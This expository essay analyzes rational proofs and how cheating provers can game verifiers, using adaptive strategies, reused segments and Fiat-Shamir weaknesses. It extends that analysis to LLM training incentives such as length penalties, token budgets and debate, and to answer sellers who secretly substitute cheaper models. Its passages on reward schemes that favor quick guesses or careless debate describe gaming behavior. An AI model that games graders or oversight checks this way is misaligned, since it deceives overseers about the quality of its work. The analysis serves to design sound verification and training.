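The proof that payment follows work relies on a new assumption about how hard it is to guess a program's states. The assumption holds for a program if no machine running for t steps can output more than t valid pairs of snapshots, except with probability ε. A pair is valid if one step of the program leads from the first snapshot to the second. The argument is then that a prover that has worked for t steps has at most t valid pairs ready. The verifier checks one of N steps at random, so the prover passes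 with probability at most t/N + ε, which gives the proportional pay that the lemma requires. The theorem is stated for a class of nondeterministic programs, which may choose between several next steps, but the protocol and the stand-alone proof are for deterministic programs. The result makes sense only for deterministic programs, since one run of a nondeterministic program that ends in "no" doesn't rule out another that ends in "yes".

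The assumption has to exclude programs with a long, predictable loop. Suppose that 99 percent of a program's steps just add 1 to a counter. The prover knows that the counter will stand at 500,000 after half a million additions, so it can write down that snapshot without running the loop. It fills in the loop's other snapshots the same way and makes up the snapshots outside the loop. The check nearly always lands inside the loop, so the prover collects the fee about 99 percent of the time for almost no work.

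Taken literally, the assumption doesn't exclude this program. It counts the pairs a machine writes out, and writing each pair takes at least one step, so no machine can write out more than t pairs in t steps. The proof needs the stronger condition that a prover that has worked for t steps can answer correctly at no more than t places in the run. The counting loop breaks this condition, and so does every other long program, because the prover can reuse the same snapshots.

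In the program with 2²⁰ steps, the prover can run only the first 1,023 steps on the real input and keep the 1,024 snapshots. It then presents this segment 1,024 times in a row as if it were the whole run, and replaces the last snapshot with one containing whatever answer it likes. Every step within a copy is valid, and only the jump at the end of each copy is invalid, so the verifier catches the prover about once in 1,024 checks. The prover passes 99.9 percent of the time after doing about a thousandth of the work, so it can collect about a thousand fees for the effort of one honest answer.

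All the computing again comes before the verifier's first question, so limiting the prover to that kind of strategy doesn't help. Repeating the protocol doesn't help either. A prover that runs half the program and presents that half twice has only two invalid steps, the jump between the copies and the step to the made-up last snapshot. For a program of about a million steps, the verifier would have to repeat the halving from scratch about 363,000 times, reading 21 snapshots each time, to reduce the prover's chance of passing to one half. Adding a step number to each snapshot wouldn't stop the prover, since it can renumber the copies with almost no effort.

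The repeated segment and the recycled gate table work for the same reason. In both protocols, the verifier usually checks a spot in the middle of the computation, where nothing connects the values to the rest of the run. The circuit descent instead starts from the claimed output and always ends at the actual input, so a false output must lead to a false value at the bottom of some path. The addition tree therefore needs only a few repetitions, while the low-memory program would need hundreds of thousands.

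Campanelli and Gennaro (2018), in *Fine-Grained Secure Computation*, take a cryptographic approach instead. They build verification methods that are secure against adversaries limited to circuits of logarithmic depth, and they mention rational provers as one application. Security rests on a widely believed separation between two classes of problems and requires no separate assumption about each program's intermediate states. The guarantee applies only if a cheating prover can't compute beyond logarithmic depth.

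## What if the prover computes only after hearing the questions?

The provers that attacked the addition tree and the low-memory program did all their computing before the verifier's first question. Campanelli and Gennaro call such provers *non-adaptive*. An *adaptive* prover waits for the verifier's questions and computes only what it needs to answer them. The proof of sequential composability in Campanelli and Gennaro's 2017 paper depends on the assumption that no rational prover is adaptive.

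### Working only where the verifier looks

The proof relies on a random check landing on finished work with probability no greater than the fraction of the full computation the prover has done. This argument fails if the prover can keep computing as the questions come in, because a few steps in the right place may earn nearly the whole fee. The assumption that a program's states are hard to guess doesn't help, because it limits how many valid steps a prover can produce, and a prover who computes after hearing the questions needs very few.

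The gate table and the batch of recomputed answers don't have this weakness, because in both the prover hands over everything before the verifier chooses what to check. The circuit descent instead reveals the verifier's path one coin toss at a time, so the prover can use each toss to decide what to compute next.

This example uses the tree that adds 1,024 long random numbers with 1,023 additions in ten levels. The attack below follows an idea in the literature, but the figures do not come from there.

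The prover sends a made-up total. When the verifier asks for the two values that feed the top addition, the prover invents one and subtracts it from the total to get the other. It does the same at the next five gates on the path. Every sum agrees, and the prover has performed six operations.

At the seventh gate, each of the two values comes from a subtree of seven additions. The prover now computes one of these subtrees and, like the level-by-level prover, reports its true value and adjusts the other value to fit. If the coin selects the true value, the prover is done. If the coin selects the false one, the prover does the same with a subtree of three additions and, after another unlucky toss, with a single addition. The prover is caught only if all three tosses are unlucky, so it passes 87.5 percent of the time.

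The adaptive prover does 6 + 8 + ½ · 4 + ¼ · 2 = 16.5 operations on average. A non-adaptive prover that computed the lowest three levels in full would do 896 additions for the same chance of passing. With the effort of one honest answer, the adaptive prover can give 62 answers, all with wrong totals, and earn about 54 times the honest fee R.

| Levels in which the prover does real additions | Average operations | Chance of passing | Answers for the effort of one honest answer | Total pay |
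|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest one | 10 | 50% | 102 | 51R |
| Lowest two | 12 | 75% | 85 | 64R |
| Lowest three | 16.5 | 87.5% | 62 | 54R |
| Lowest four | 26.25 | 93.75% | 39 | 37R |

Bigger problems make the attack more profitable, because the work it takes grows with the depth of the tree, while the work of answering honestly grows with the tree's size. On a tree that adds up about a million numbers, the plan in the third row takes 26.5 operations, and a prover using it can earn about 35,000 fees with the work needed for one honest answer.

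Repeating the descent deters an adaptive prover less than a non-adaptive one. For the smaller tree, six descents were enough to deter every non-adaptive plan considered. An adaptive prover can answer six descents using about 99 operations, with a 45 percent chance of passing them all, so for the effort of one honest answer it still earns about 4.6R on average.

If the prover has only one problem to answer, the plan in the third row saves about 1,006 operations but loses an eighth of the fee, so it is unprofitable for any fee above roughly 8,000. The reward gap also holds against adaptive provers.

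### An artifact of the proof?

The 2015 paper suggested that the restriction to non-adaptive provers was probably needed only to simplify the proof. But it also described an adaptive strategy in which the prover computes one subcircuit correctly in each round. Its only composability result that covers adaptive provers requires so many descents that the verifier would do better to add up the numbers itself.

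By 2017 Campanelli and Gennaro knew of an attack on their own low-memory protocol. The prover answers at random until the last round and then computes a single valid step of the program. By their account, the attack fails only if the verifier checks the program's initial snapshot, so it almost always succeeds.

That figure seems too high if the verifier compares the last pair of snapshots with the ones it already has, as the protocol's description implies. Before the last round, the prover has sent two snapshots that are supposed to be two steps apart. It can compute a middle snapshot that follows from the earlier one, but the step from there to the later one will almost always be wrong, and the coin picks that step half the time.

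If the prover does slightly more work, the attack is as strong as claimed. In a run of 2²⁰ steps, the prover makes up snapshots for ten rounds, until the two ends of the interval are 1,024 steps apart. It then runs the program 512 steps forward from the earlier end and reports the resulting state. After each unlucky toss, it does the same over half the distance. On average, the prover runs about 683 steps in total, and it is caught once in 1,024 attempts. Ignoring the effort of inventing snapshots, it could collect about 1,500 fees for the effort of one honest run.

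Without the restriction, the efficient versions of both protocols fail, and the verifier needs some way to make provers compute in advance.

### Deadlines

One way to prevent this is for the verifier to demand immediate replies and pay nothing for late ones, so the prover has no time to compute between questions. Cryptographers had already used such timing assumptions in other protocols.

An honest prover must then store every snapshot of its run, since it can't recompute them when asked. For 2²⁰ snapshots of 1,000 bits each, that takes about 130 megabytes, though the program itself needs only 1,000 bits of memory to run. For 2⁴⁰ snapshots, it takes about 137 terabytes. The prover could instead store only every 1,024th snapshot and recompute the ones in between when asked. But the deadline would then have to allow for up to 1,023 steps, which is enough time for the cheating prover above,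 since it never needs more than 512 steps in one round.

Campanelli and Gennaro themselves point out a worse difficulty: messages over a network will probably take longer than the cheating does. If a processor carries out a billion simple steps a second and the deadline has to allow 20 milliseconds for network delay, the prover could do all 1,023 additions in the tree almost 20,000 times in those 20 milliseconds.

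Longer computations don't solve this. A run of 2⁴⁰ steps would take the same processor 18 minutes, but the cheating prover can send invented snapshots until the remaining interval is short enough. With 20 million steps available in each round, it can reduce its chance of being caught to about one in 34 million.

### Committing before the questions

The verifier can also make the prover fix its whole computation before it hears the questions. In the gate-table protocol, a trusted storage service enforces this. Campanelli and Gennaro suggest a *Merkle tree*, which needs no such service.

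The prover hashes its snapshots into a tree of fingerprints, as in Kong and colleagues' mechanism, and sends the top fingerprint to the verifier before the first question. When the verifier asks for a snapshot, the prover sends it with the neighboring fingerprints on the path to the top. The verifier recomputes the top fingerprint and pays nothing if it doesn't match. With 2²⁰ snapshots, each reply includes 20 fingerprints, or 5,120 bits at 256 bits each.

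The prover can still compute after hearing a question, but it can no longer change its answer. Commitment turns an adaptive prover into a non-adaptive one, but it doesn't repair the proofs for non-adaptive provers. A prover that presents copies of one short segment of a run can commit to those copies, and because their fingerprints are identical, it needs to hash the segment only once.

The verifier could prevent that reuse by requiring each hash to cover the step number and the name of the problem. The prover would then have to hash every copy separately, and its chance of passing could not exceed the share of the snapshots it had hashed. If hashing the run takes ten times as much effort as computing it, a cheating prover can earn at most about 1.1 fees for the effort of one honest answer. This bound is not from the literature either. But the customer would be paying mostly for hashing.

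Commitments already take up much of the prover's time in conventional proof systems. In the systems that *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* builds on, the prover commits to polynomials and then proves their values at points the verifier chooses. The paper keeps commitments for the prover's private data but uses the circuit descent for public data, which the verifier can look up. This saves cryptographic work and is sound for a single problem. But with a queue of problems, an adaptive prover could again compute only along the path of the descent.

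A Merkle tree also protects the verifier only if the prover can't find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. A prover with unlimited computing power could find such pairs and choose between them after hearing the question, so the guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power. Its strength depends on the hash function. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects that some of the algorithms now emerging from AI laboratories will break cryptosystems in use today. He is much less confident about which ones, and he reports nothing about hash functions in particular.

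The prover can also make a weaker form of commitment. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on interactive proofs for AI safety, the prover sends checksums of its intermediate data at the start, then shows at each later stage that the data it is using match them. If the verifier accepts, the input to each stage is effectively fixed. This is a conventional proof with no payments, and the prover must do extra proving at every stage, but a similar device might hold an adaptive prover to its first answers.

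### Replacing the questions with a hash

Many systems would work better without live questions. On a blockchain, for example, a smart contract would ideally receive one message, check it and release the money. The standard tool for this is the *Fiat-Shamir transform*, in which the prover obtains each question by hashing the conversation so far, and the verifier later recomputes the hashes. The transform also rules out a deadline, because the prover generates the questions in private.

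Campanelli and Datta (2024) examined two representative rational proofs, Azar and Micali's counting protocol with Brier's rule and the circuit descent, and found that neither survives the transform.

A rational verifier reads only a few bits of the input, so the basic version of the transform can't hash the whole input. It hashes the function, the claimed output and the prover's messages. Campanelli and Datta attack the descent with a tree of AND gates, which outputs 1 only if every input bit is 1.

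Suppose there are 1,024 input bits, all of them ones. An honest prover claims the output 1 and reports two ones at every gate. The hashes pick a path down the tree, and the verifier compares the two bits at the end of it with the input. If any of the other 1,022 bits is changed to 0, the correct output becomes 0, but the old proof still leads to the same path and the same two bits, so the prover can reuse it and earn the full fee. A live verifier tossing fresh coins would reach the gate with the changed bit with probability 1/512 on each descent.

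This especially helps a prover with a queue of problems. For a given tree of AND gates, the path depends only on messages that are the same every time. Unless the system adds something new to the hash for each problem, the prover can compute the path once and resubmit the same proof for every input that has ones in those two positions.

Campanelli and Datta then try a stronger transform, in which every hash also covers a fingerprint of the entire input. This stops the attack above, but they find another. The prover takes an input whose left half is all zeros and whose right half is all ones, and claims that the output is 1. If the first hash sends the check to the right half, every value there agrees with the claim and the prover collects the fee. If it doesn't, the prover replaces one AND gate at the far left of the tree with an OR gate. The correct output is still 0, but the function has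 changed, so the new hash is again equally likely to pick either half. With 1,024 bits, the prover has 256 such variants and needs to try two on average.

A customer who insists on a particular function would block this version, since the prover succeeds by choosing the function. With the addition tree, the prover can get new tosses more easily by changing the numbers it invents. It makes up values down to the last two levels, computes one real addition, and changes an invented number if the hash selects the false value. Each try has an even chance of success, so the prover almost always passes after about 12 arithmetic operations and a similar number of hashes, even if the function and the input are fixed. Repeating the descent hardly helps the customer, because the prover can retry each descent.

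These attacks work even if the hash function behaves like a random one. For conventional proofs, the transform is usually safe under that assumption, and the known failures come from particular hash functions. In *How to prove false statements*, Rothblum notes that earlier examples of such failures all involved protocols designed to fail, and presents a practical attack. Campanelli and Datta expect their attacks to extend to other rational proofs but leave the general result to future work.

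### Making a false proof expensive

The 2018 paper by Campanelli and Gennaro instead assumes that the prover is paid only for a valid proof, and that a convincing proof of a false answer takes more computation than the right answer and its proof together. A prover that can do only enough computation for one honest answer can then collect at most one fee, regardless of when it computes.

Their construction hides the check among the questions. It uses *homomorphic encryption*, which lets someone compute on encrypted data without being able to read it.

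1. In advance, the customer encrypts several dummy inputs and computes the encrypted result for each.
2. When a real input arrives, the customer encrypts it the same number of times and shuffles these copies among the dummies.
3. The prover computes the function on every item and returns the encrypted results.
4. The customer checks that the dummies gave the expected results and that all the real copies decrypt to the same value.

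With ten dummies and ten real copies, a prover that wants a false answer accepted has to change exactly the ten real results. It can't tell which those are, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten items out of twenty, so guessing almost never works. A prover that skips a single item and returns junk for it will normally fail a check. Waiting doesn't help either, because all the questions arrive at once and none of them shows which items will be checked.

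The customer's preparation takes more work than computing the function directly, so it saves work only if the customer has many inputs for the same function. Reusing the dummies would let the prover learn to recognize them. Campanelli and Gennaro therefore add another layer of encryption to the whole exchange, with a new key each time.

The scheme covers only functions with very shallow circuits, whose depth stays constant as the input grows. A prover that can compute beyond logarithmic depth may be able to break the encryption. The scheme also measures computation by depth, the time it takes when any number of gates can work at once, whereas an effort budget limits total work. A prover with many processors can solve a thousand shallow problems in parallel using no more depth than it needs for one.

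Campanelli and Gennaro suggest a computer chip from an untrusted manufacturer as a suitable setting, because the chip's area and power supply limit how much extra computing a dishonest design could do. They also mention the *verifier's dilemma* on blockchains such as Ethereum, where participants called miners compete to add blocks of transactions. A miner who stops to check a complicated transaction may lose the reward to one who accepts it unchecked. Short proofs of validity would remove the dilemma, and a false proof would only need to take more computation to produce than a true one.

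The scheme's one unproved assumption is that two classes of problems are separate. This is milder than what most cryptography needs, and it could hold even if P equaled NP. But widely held beliefs about hardness sometimes turn out to be wrong. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. He also reports that both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture that separates two classes of algebraic computation. The separation that Campanelli and Gennaro assume might also be proved or refuted.

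For a queue of ordinary problems, the useful version would measure computational effort by running time. Campanelli and Gennaro would like a false proof to take time proportional to T² when computing the function takes time T, so that faking a thousand-step computation would take on the order of a million steps. They suggest Ralph Merkle's 1978 key-exchange method as a possible starting point, because an eavesdropper needs about T² time to learn a key that the honest parties agree on in time T.

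In 2017 they also asked whether any rational proof could be sequentially composable against adaptive provers, or could at least work with a looser deadline. When Campanelli and Datta reviewed the field seven years later, they listed only the 2015 and 2017 papers as work on rational proofs that are safe to reuse across many problems.

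## Where does the same incentive arise for AI models?

Azar and Micali designed rational proofs for a prover that works for money. A language model earns no money, but developers train it with a numerical reward, and every answer it writes takes computation. The number of *tokens* (pieces of text about the length of a short word) in an answer is a fair measure of that computation. Companies that sell a model's answers do work for money, so the prover can be either the model or the company that runs it.

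| In the theory | Training a model | Selling a model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | The model | The company that runs it |
| Verifier | The program that grades the answers | The customer |
| Problem | One training problem | One query |
| Reward | A score | The price |
| Cost | Tokens | Computing power |
| Effort budget | A token limit, if there is one | The chips available |
| Supply of problems | Usually fixed in advance | As many queries as customers send |

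*Reinforcement learning* is the stage of training in which a model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more common. A model trained this way does not necessarily try to maximize its reward, so the theory shows only which behavior the scoring rewards.

### A fixed number of attempts

The same incentive does not arise in ordinary reinforcement learning. A widely used method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), draws a fixed number of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If the developer schedules eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems, the grader scores 8,000 answers whether the model writes 50 tokens per answer or 2,000, so a model that finishes early gets no extra problems.

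The reward used to train a model usually doesn't depend on how many tokens it uses. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer of 50 tokens earns the same reward as one of 2,000. According to *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the standard objective depends only on the probability of success and ignores how early the solution comes. If anything, this favors writing too much, since a model gains from any extra reasoning that makes it slightly more likely to be right. The developer pays for those tokens, so laboratories have started to account for their cost in training.

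### Pricing the tokens in one answer

The most direct way to create this incentive is a length penalty. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes one in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). If an answer uses ℓ reasoning tokens, the algorithm subtracts kℓ/L from its reward, up to a maximum deduction. L is a reference length, and k sets how strong the penalty is. Each prompt states an effort level from 1 to 100, and k falls exponentially as the level rises. The model therefore learns to reason longer when the prompt asks for more effort.

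An appendix to the DeepSeek report works out what this rewards. Let p(ℓ) be the chance of solving a given problem after ℓ tokens. The best length maximizes p(ℓ) − kℓ/L, and at that length

p′(ℓ) = k/L.

The model should therefore keep reasoning until the next token adds less to its chance of success than it costs. Halpern and Pass's agent, which paid two cents for each signal, followed the same rule.

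Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time with 2,000 tokens and 90 percent of the time with 10,000. If a correct answer earns 1 and each thousand tokens carries a penalty of 0.03, the short answer earns 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64 on average and the long one 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so the penalty makes the short answer the better choice. If a correct answer earns 2 instead, the short answer earns 1.34 on average and the long one 1.50. Raising the reward makes the longer reasoning worthwhile again, just as a large enough multiplier M made honest counting worthwhile for a prover with one problem.

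A length penalty can also make giving up the best choice. On a harder problem, 10,000 tokens might bring only a 20 percent chance of success. With the same penalty per token and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, trying earns −0.1 on average, while an empty answer earns 0. *HMPO* (2026) warns that a naive penalty encourages very short wrong answers, and its own method rewards brevity only in correct ones. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, similarly penalizes length only in successful runs. A completed success earns 1 if it uses at most N tokens and 1 − α ln(n/N) if it uses a larger number n, where α sets the strength of the penalty. As long as success still earns something, trying a hard problem is then never worse than giving up.

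Other developers limit the length of each answer. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes ThinkPrune, a method that cuts off and penalizes answers over a strict limit. According to *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), ThinkPrune tightens the limit as training proceeds. A softer limit in *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) gives full credit for length up to 1,596 tokens, then steadily less credit up to a hard maximum of 4,096.

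Length penalties and limits on single answers are both examples of the single costly problem. A model that stops early may avoid a deduction, but it can't use the tokens it saved on another problem. DeepSeek's training for teams of agents is another example. It penalizes the time a task would take from start to finish, which depends on the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. A team can therefore reduce the penalty by working in parallel, but it doesn't get another task by finishing sooner.

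### Sharing one budget among several problems

In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model can use tokens it saves on one problem to solve the others. Each prompt contains three mathematics problems, and the model has 5,120 tokens for all three solutions. Apart from a small check on format, the reward is the fraction of the three answers that are correct. The reward doesn't penalize token use, but a long solution to the first problem leaves fewer tokens for the others.

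This is throughput pressure on a small scale. Suppose a careful solution takes 4,000 tokens and is right 90 percent of the time, while a quick one takes 1,700 and is right 70 percent of the time. Three quick solutions fit into the budget and give 2.1 correct answers on average. One careful solution gives 0.9 and leaves too few tokens for even a quick attempt at a second problem. As with the multiplier M, a larger reward for each correct answer wouldn't change which strategy earns more.

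There are only three problems. With a budget of 12,000 tokens, the model could solve them all carefully and get 2.7 right on average, so it would have no reason to hurry. Yang and colleagues want the model to be under pressure to hurry, because they regard much of the reasoning this removes as repetition.

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a model on a similar exam with three problems and a total of 1,024 tokens. They treat it as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. The model must answer in order, so it has to weigh using tokens now against saving them for later problems. Before each solution, it predicts its level of token use, and it may skip a problem that doesn't look worth the tokens. It scores a point only if the answer is correct and the predicted level matches the tokens used.

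Letting the model skip a problem gives it an honest way to save effort, but under this scoring formula a skipped problem and a wrong answer both score zero. A quick guess has a small chance of earning a point if the model correctly predicts the effort it will use, so the reward still favors guessing wherever a guess takes almost no effort. Zhao and colleagues partly counter this with an earlier stage of training, in which the model imitates examples of skipping problems it has persistently failed.

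### Training in which short answers arrive first

Long answers also slow down training. *DORA* (2026) describes the two ways of scheduling it. In synchronous training, each step waits until every attempt from the previous step has finished. In asynchronous training, the algorithm goes ahead with the attempts that are ready, even if an earlier version of the model wrote part of them.

DeepSeek now trains this way for nearly all its reinforcement learning, and reports that short attempts dominate the first batches because they finish first. It discards some of these short attempts so that the model does not adapt to overly short answers, and limits how many attempts from each dataset run at once.

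A short attempt also frees a place for a new problem, but this doesn't amount to throughput pressure, because the algorithm doesn't credit the attempt with rewards from problems that start after it. The algorithm scores each attempt against others on the same problem at the same effort level, so a hasty wrong answer still scores below a correct one. The surplus of short attempts should fade once the first long ones finish, because long attempts then finish about as often as they start. A smaller bias may remain, since DeepSeek ignores tokens from very old versions of the model, and long attempts are more likely to contain them.

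The training formula can introduce a different bias. The version in *COPC* (2026) divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. If two correct answers score 0.5 above average, each token of a 2,000-token answer gets five times the encouragement of a token in a 10,000-token answer. For two wrong answers of these lengths, each token of the longer one gets only a fifth of the discouragement. The formula therefore favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones, which is not the same as rewarding haste. Zhao and colleagues leave out the division because they want the exam score alone to determine how long the model reasons.

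| Arrangement | What finishing early brings | Closest case in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of attempts, no penalty | Nothing | One problem, free computation |
| Length penalty | A smaller deduction | One costly problem |
| Limit on each answer | Nothing, if the answer is under the limit | One problem, limited effort |
| Limit shared by several problems | Tokens for the remaining problems | A short queue |
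| Asynchronous training | More weight in early batches | None |
| Division by length | Larger changes per token, for right and wrong answers | None |

### What a million tokens can buy

A shared budget comes closer to the original theory when the supply of problems is large. Zhao and colleagues mention a coding agent that has to review several proposed changes to a program under one usage limit. If there are always more changes to review, and the agent's score is the number it gets right, it can use the tokens it saves on one change to review others and raise its score.

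With a million tokens, the model that is right 70 percent of the time using 2,000 tokens and 90 percent of the time using 10,000 can write 500 short answers, of which 350 are correct, or 100 long ones, of which 90 are correct. A perfect grader that gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one therefore gives almost four times as much total reward for the short answers. But 150 of the short answers are wrong, and the customer can't tell which ones unless the grader labels them.

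The grader could instead subtract an amount w for each wrong answer. The two methods earn the same when

500(0.7 − 0.3w) = 100(0.9 − 0.1w),

which gives w = 260/140, or about 1.86. Both then earn about 71 over the whole budget, and any larger penalty favors the long answers. In training, such a penalty needs no deposit, because the score is only a number.

A penalty that makes two methods earn the same may still let a third earn more. If the model is right 80 percent of the time with 4,000 tokens, it can write 250 such answers and earn about 107 at a penalty of 1.86, more than with either of the other two methods. The longest answers do best only when the penalty exceeds 2.75. The penalty also has an upper limit, because at 9 even answers that are right 90 percent of the time earn nothing on average.

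With a fixed number of attempts, the same penalty would have much less effect. Rewarding a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with −1.86 is the same as rewarding a right answer with 2.86 and subtracting 1.86 from every attempt. GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group's average. With a token budget, the model incurs the constant 500 times if it hurries and only 100 times if it doesn't.

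Figures from the DeepSeek report show that the size of the problem depends heavily on the task. Across eight reasoning tests, raising the effort level from 25 to 100 lifted average accuracy from 67.1 to 76.3 percent but used about two and a half times as many tokens, so the lower setting gave roughly 2.2 times as many correct answers per token. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, accuracy rose from 25.3 to 65.6 percent as the average answer grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens. A million tokens would yield about 8.7 correct answers at the lower setting and 7.6 at the higher one. If each correct answer earned 1 point, a penalty of 0.05 points for each wrong answer would make the two settings score equally per token.

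Accuracy on Apex comes much closer to satisfying the Unique Inner State Assumption. In the illustrative example, a fifth of the tokens gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, but the assumption allows only about 20 percent. Any accuracy curve with diminishing returns from the first token breaks the assumption, because it rises fastest at the start and so lies above the straight line from no effort to full effort.

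The returns need not diminish from the first token. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) describes a "burn-in" period on complex tasks, during which a reasoning model generates tokens but its accuracy stays at zero. Because answers shorter than the burn-in are never correct, throughput pressure would push the model toward the length that yields the most correct answers per token rather than toward instant guesses. On a multiple-choice question, throughput pressure can still favor instant guesses, because a guess takes almost no tokens and may be correct.

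### Two debaters in a hurry

In *debate*, a proposed method for supervising AI, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater has an incentive to think carefully, partly because its opponent may expose a mistake. The example below is an illustration, not a result from the literature.

Suppose careful play takes C times as much effort as careless play and always beats it. When both debaters play the same way, each wins half the time. Each debater has a fixed budget of effort, meets opponents from a large pool, and can start a new debate whenever it finishes one. Let one unit be the effort that one careless debate takes. With C = 5, a debater's average reward per unit is as follows.

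| Own play | Opponent's play | Pay of 1 or 0 | Pay of +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Careless | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careful | Careless | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Careless | Careful | 0 | −1 |
| Careful | Careful | 0.1 | 0 |

When a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, a careless debater among careless opponents averages ½ per unit of effort. If it becomes careful, it wins every debate but scores only 1/C per unit of effort. Mutual carelessness is therefore stable once C exceeds 2. Mutual care is also stable, because a careless debater among careful ones always loses. But with C = 5, a careful debater does better than a careless one only if more than three quarters of the opponents are careful, and with C = 10, only if more than eight ninths are.

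When a win scores +1 and a loss −1, careless debaters average zero against each other. Any of them can score 1/C by becoming careful, which is always positive, so mutual carelessness is never stable. Mutual care is stable because a debater who became careless would score −1 in every debate.

The result holds even if careful play sometimes loses to careless play. Suppose careful play wins 70 percent of the time and C = 5. With rewards of 1 or 0, a debater facing a careful opponent does better by being careless, earning 0.3 per unit of effort instead of 0.1. With rewards of +1 or −1, care is still the better choice against either kind of opponent. The result does require that the judge prefer the careful debater more than half the time and that the debater be unable to leave. A debater that paid for its own computation would lose money in a contest between two careful players, so it would rather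 not take part.

The same incentive arises if developers reward debaters for the number of wins they collect within a token or time budget. A training run with a fixed number of debates does not create it under either rule.

### Companies that sell answers

A company that sells a model's answers fits the theory better than a model in training. It pays for computing power, has a limited number of chips, and receives a steady supply of queries. It can usually swap the advertised model for a cheaper one without the customer noticing. Campanelli and Gennaro, writing with Anchuri and other colleagues, connect this temptation to rational proofs in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). They suggest that a customer could pay only if the answer passes a check.

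Most sellers charge a fixed price per token instead. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that this gives them an incentive to bill for more tokens. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, the seller can claim it used four, and the customer sees the same word either way. Sreenivas and Larson add that such a seller gains both from needlessly long reasoning and from secretly using a cheaper model. The seller then skimps on the computation behind each token, though the answer may be longer than necessary.

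Economists call the general problem *moral hazard*, in which one party takes a hidden action that harms another. The usual remedy is to pay for results. In Sreenivas and Larson's version, the seller receives a share of the value of its answer and privately chooses a model and a number of tokens. A larger share leads it to use more tokens and, in many cases, to switch to the better model once the share passes a threshold. Raising the pay works in this setting, which has the same structure as the single costly problem.

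Checking work can cost the customer as much as they would gain from it. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, in which good work costs the seller 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, but checking it costs the customer another 1, so the customer is left with nothing. The paper proposes starting with a rough check, such as measuring the answer's length, and paying for a detailed one only when the first result makes it worthwhile. Payments in these contracts can't be negative, as in a rational proof.

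Paying for each success can fail for the same reason that Brier's rule failed with a queue. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) consider a customer who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds and then leaves. The seller collects one fee whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower expected cost per success. In test results for two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds 61 percent of the time at a cost of 27.03, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50 percent of the time at a cost of 8.05. The seller therefore prefers Sonnet, because one success costs it about 16 with Sonnet and 44 with Opus.

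If the customer made only one attempt, a large enough fee would solve the problem. The seller would choose Opus once the fee for a success exceeded about 173, because the 11 percentage point increase in the chance of collecting it would then cover the extra 18.98 in cost. For a customer who stops at the first success, no fee is large enough, because the seller collects the same fee with either model.

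The same holds for a seller with limited chips and many customers who each pay per success. With the same computing power, the seller collects about 2.75 times as many fees by running Sonnet as by running Opus, however large the fee is. This meets the theory's condition for a careless answer to be more profitable, since Sonnet earns 82 percent of Opus's reward at 30 percent of the cost.

Velasevic and colleagues solve the stopping problem by tying payment to a running statistical test of whether the results look more like the promised model's or the cheaper one's. The seller then does best by using the promised model, no matter when the customer leaves. They compare the cost of the two models for one customer and don't limit the seller's total computing power, so the theorem doesn't cover a seller that could use the chips it saves to serve someone else.

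### Evidence of substitution

The clearest evidence of swapped models comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow" services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services closely. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic responses. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers.

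Such a test can't prove which model produced an answer, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about the resellers' motives or about the 14 services they didn't test. A change of model isn't always a downgrade. According to *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), DeepSeek silently redirected one of its own services to a newer and reportedly stronger model in September 2026.

A subtler way to save money is *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with less precision so that it takes less computing power to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that quantized copies score almost the same as the originals on standard tests, so a customer who relies on those tests would rarely notice. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detects these copies better by using specially chosen prompts. For one very small model, about 72 queries were enough to detect a seller that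 sent a tenth of its traffic to a 4-bit copy instead of the 16-bit original. With a poorly chosen prompt, the test flagged the copy hardly more often than the original.

Anchuri and colleagues check the computation itself. The seller uses a Merkle tree to commit to all the intermediate values of the model's calculation. The customer then checks one random path from the output back to the input, as in Campanelli and Gennaro's circuit descent. Anchuri and colleagues rejected checking a single random value, as in Azar's gate table, because false answers mostly left errors near the output. Their method takes the seller milliseconds, whereas a full cryptographic proof for a large language model can take about 15 minutes.

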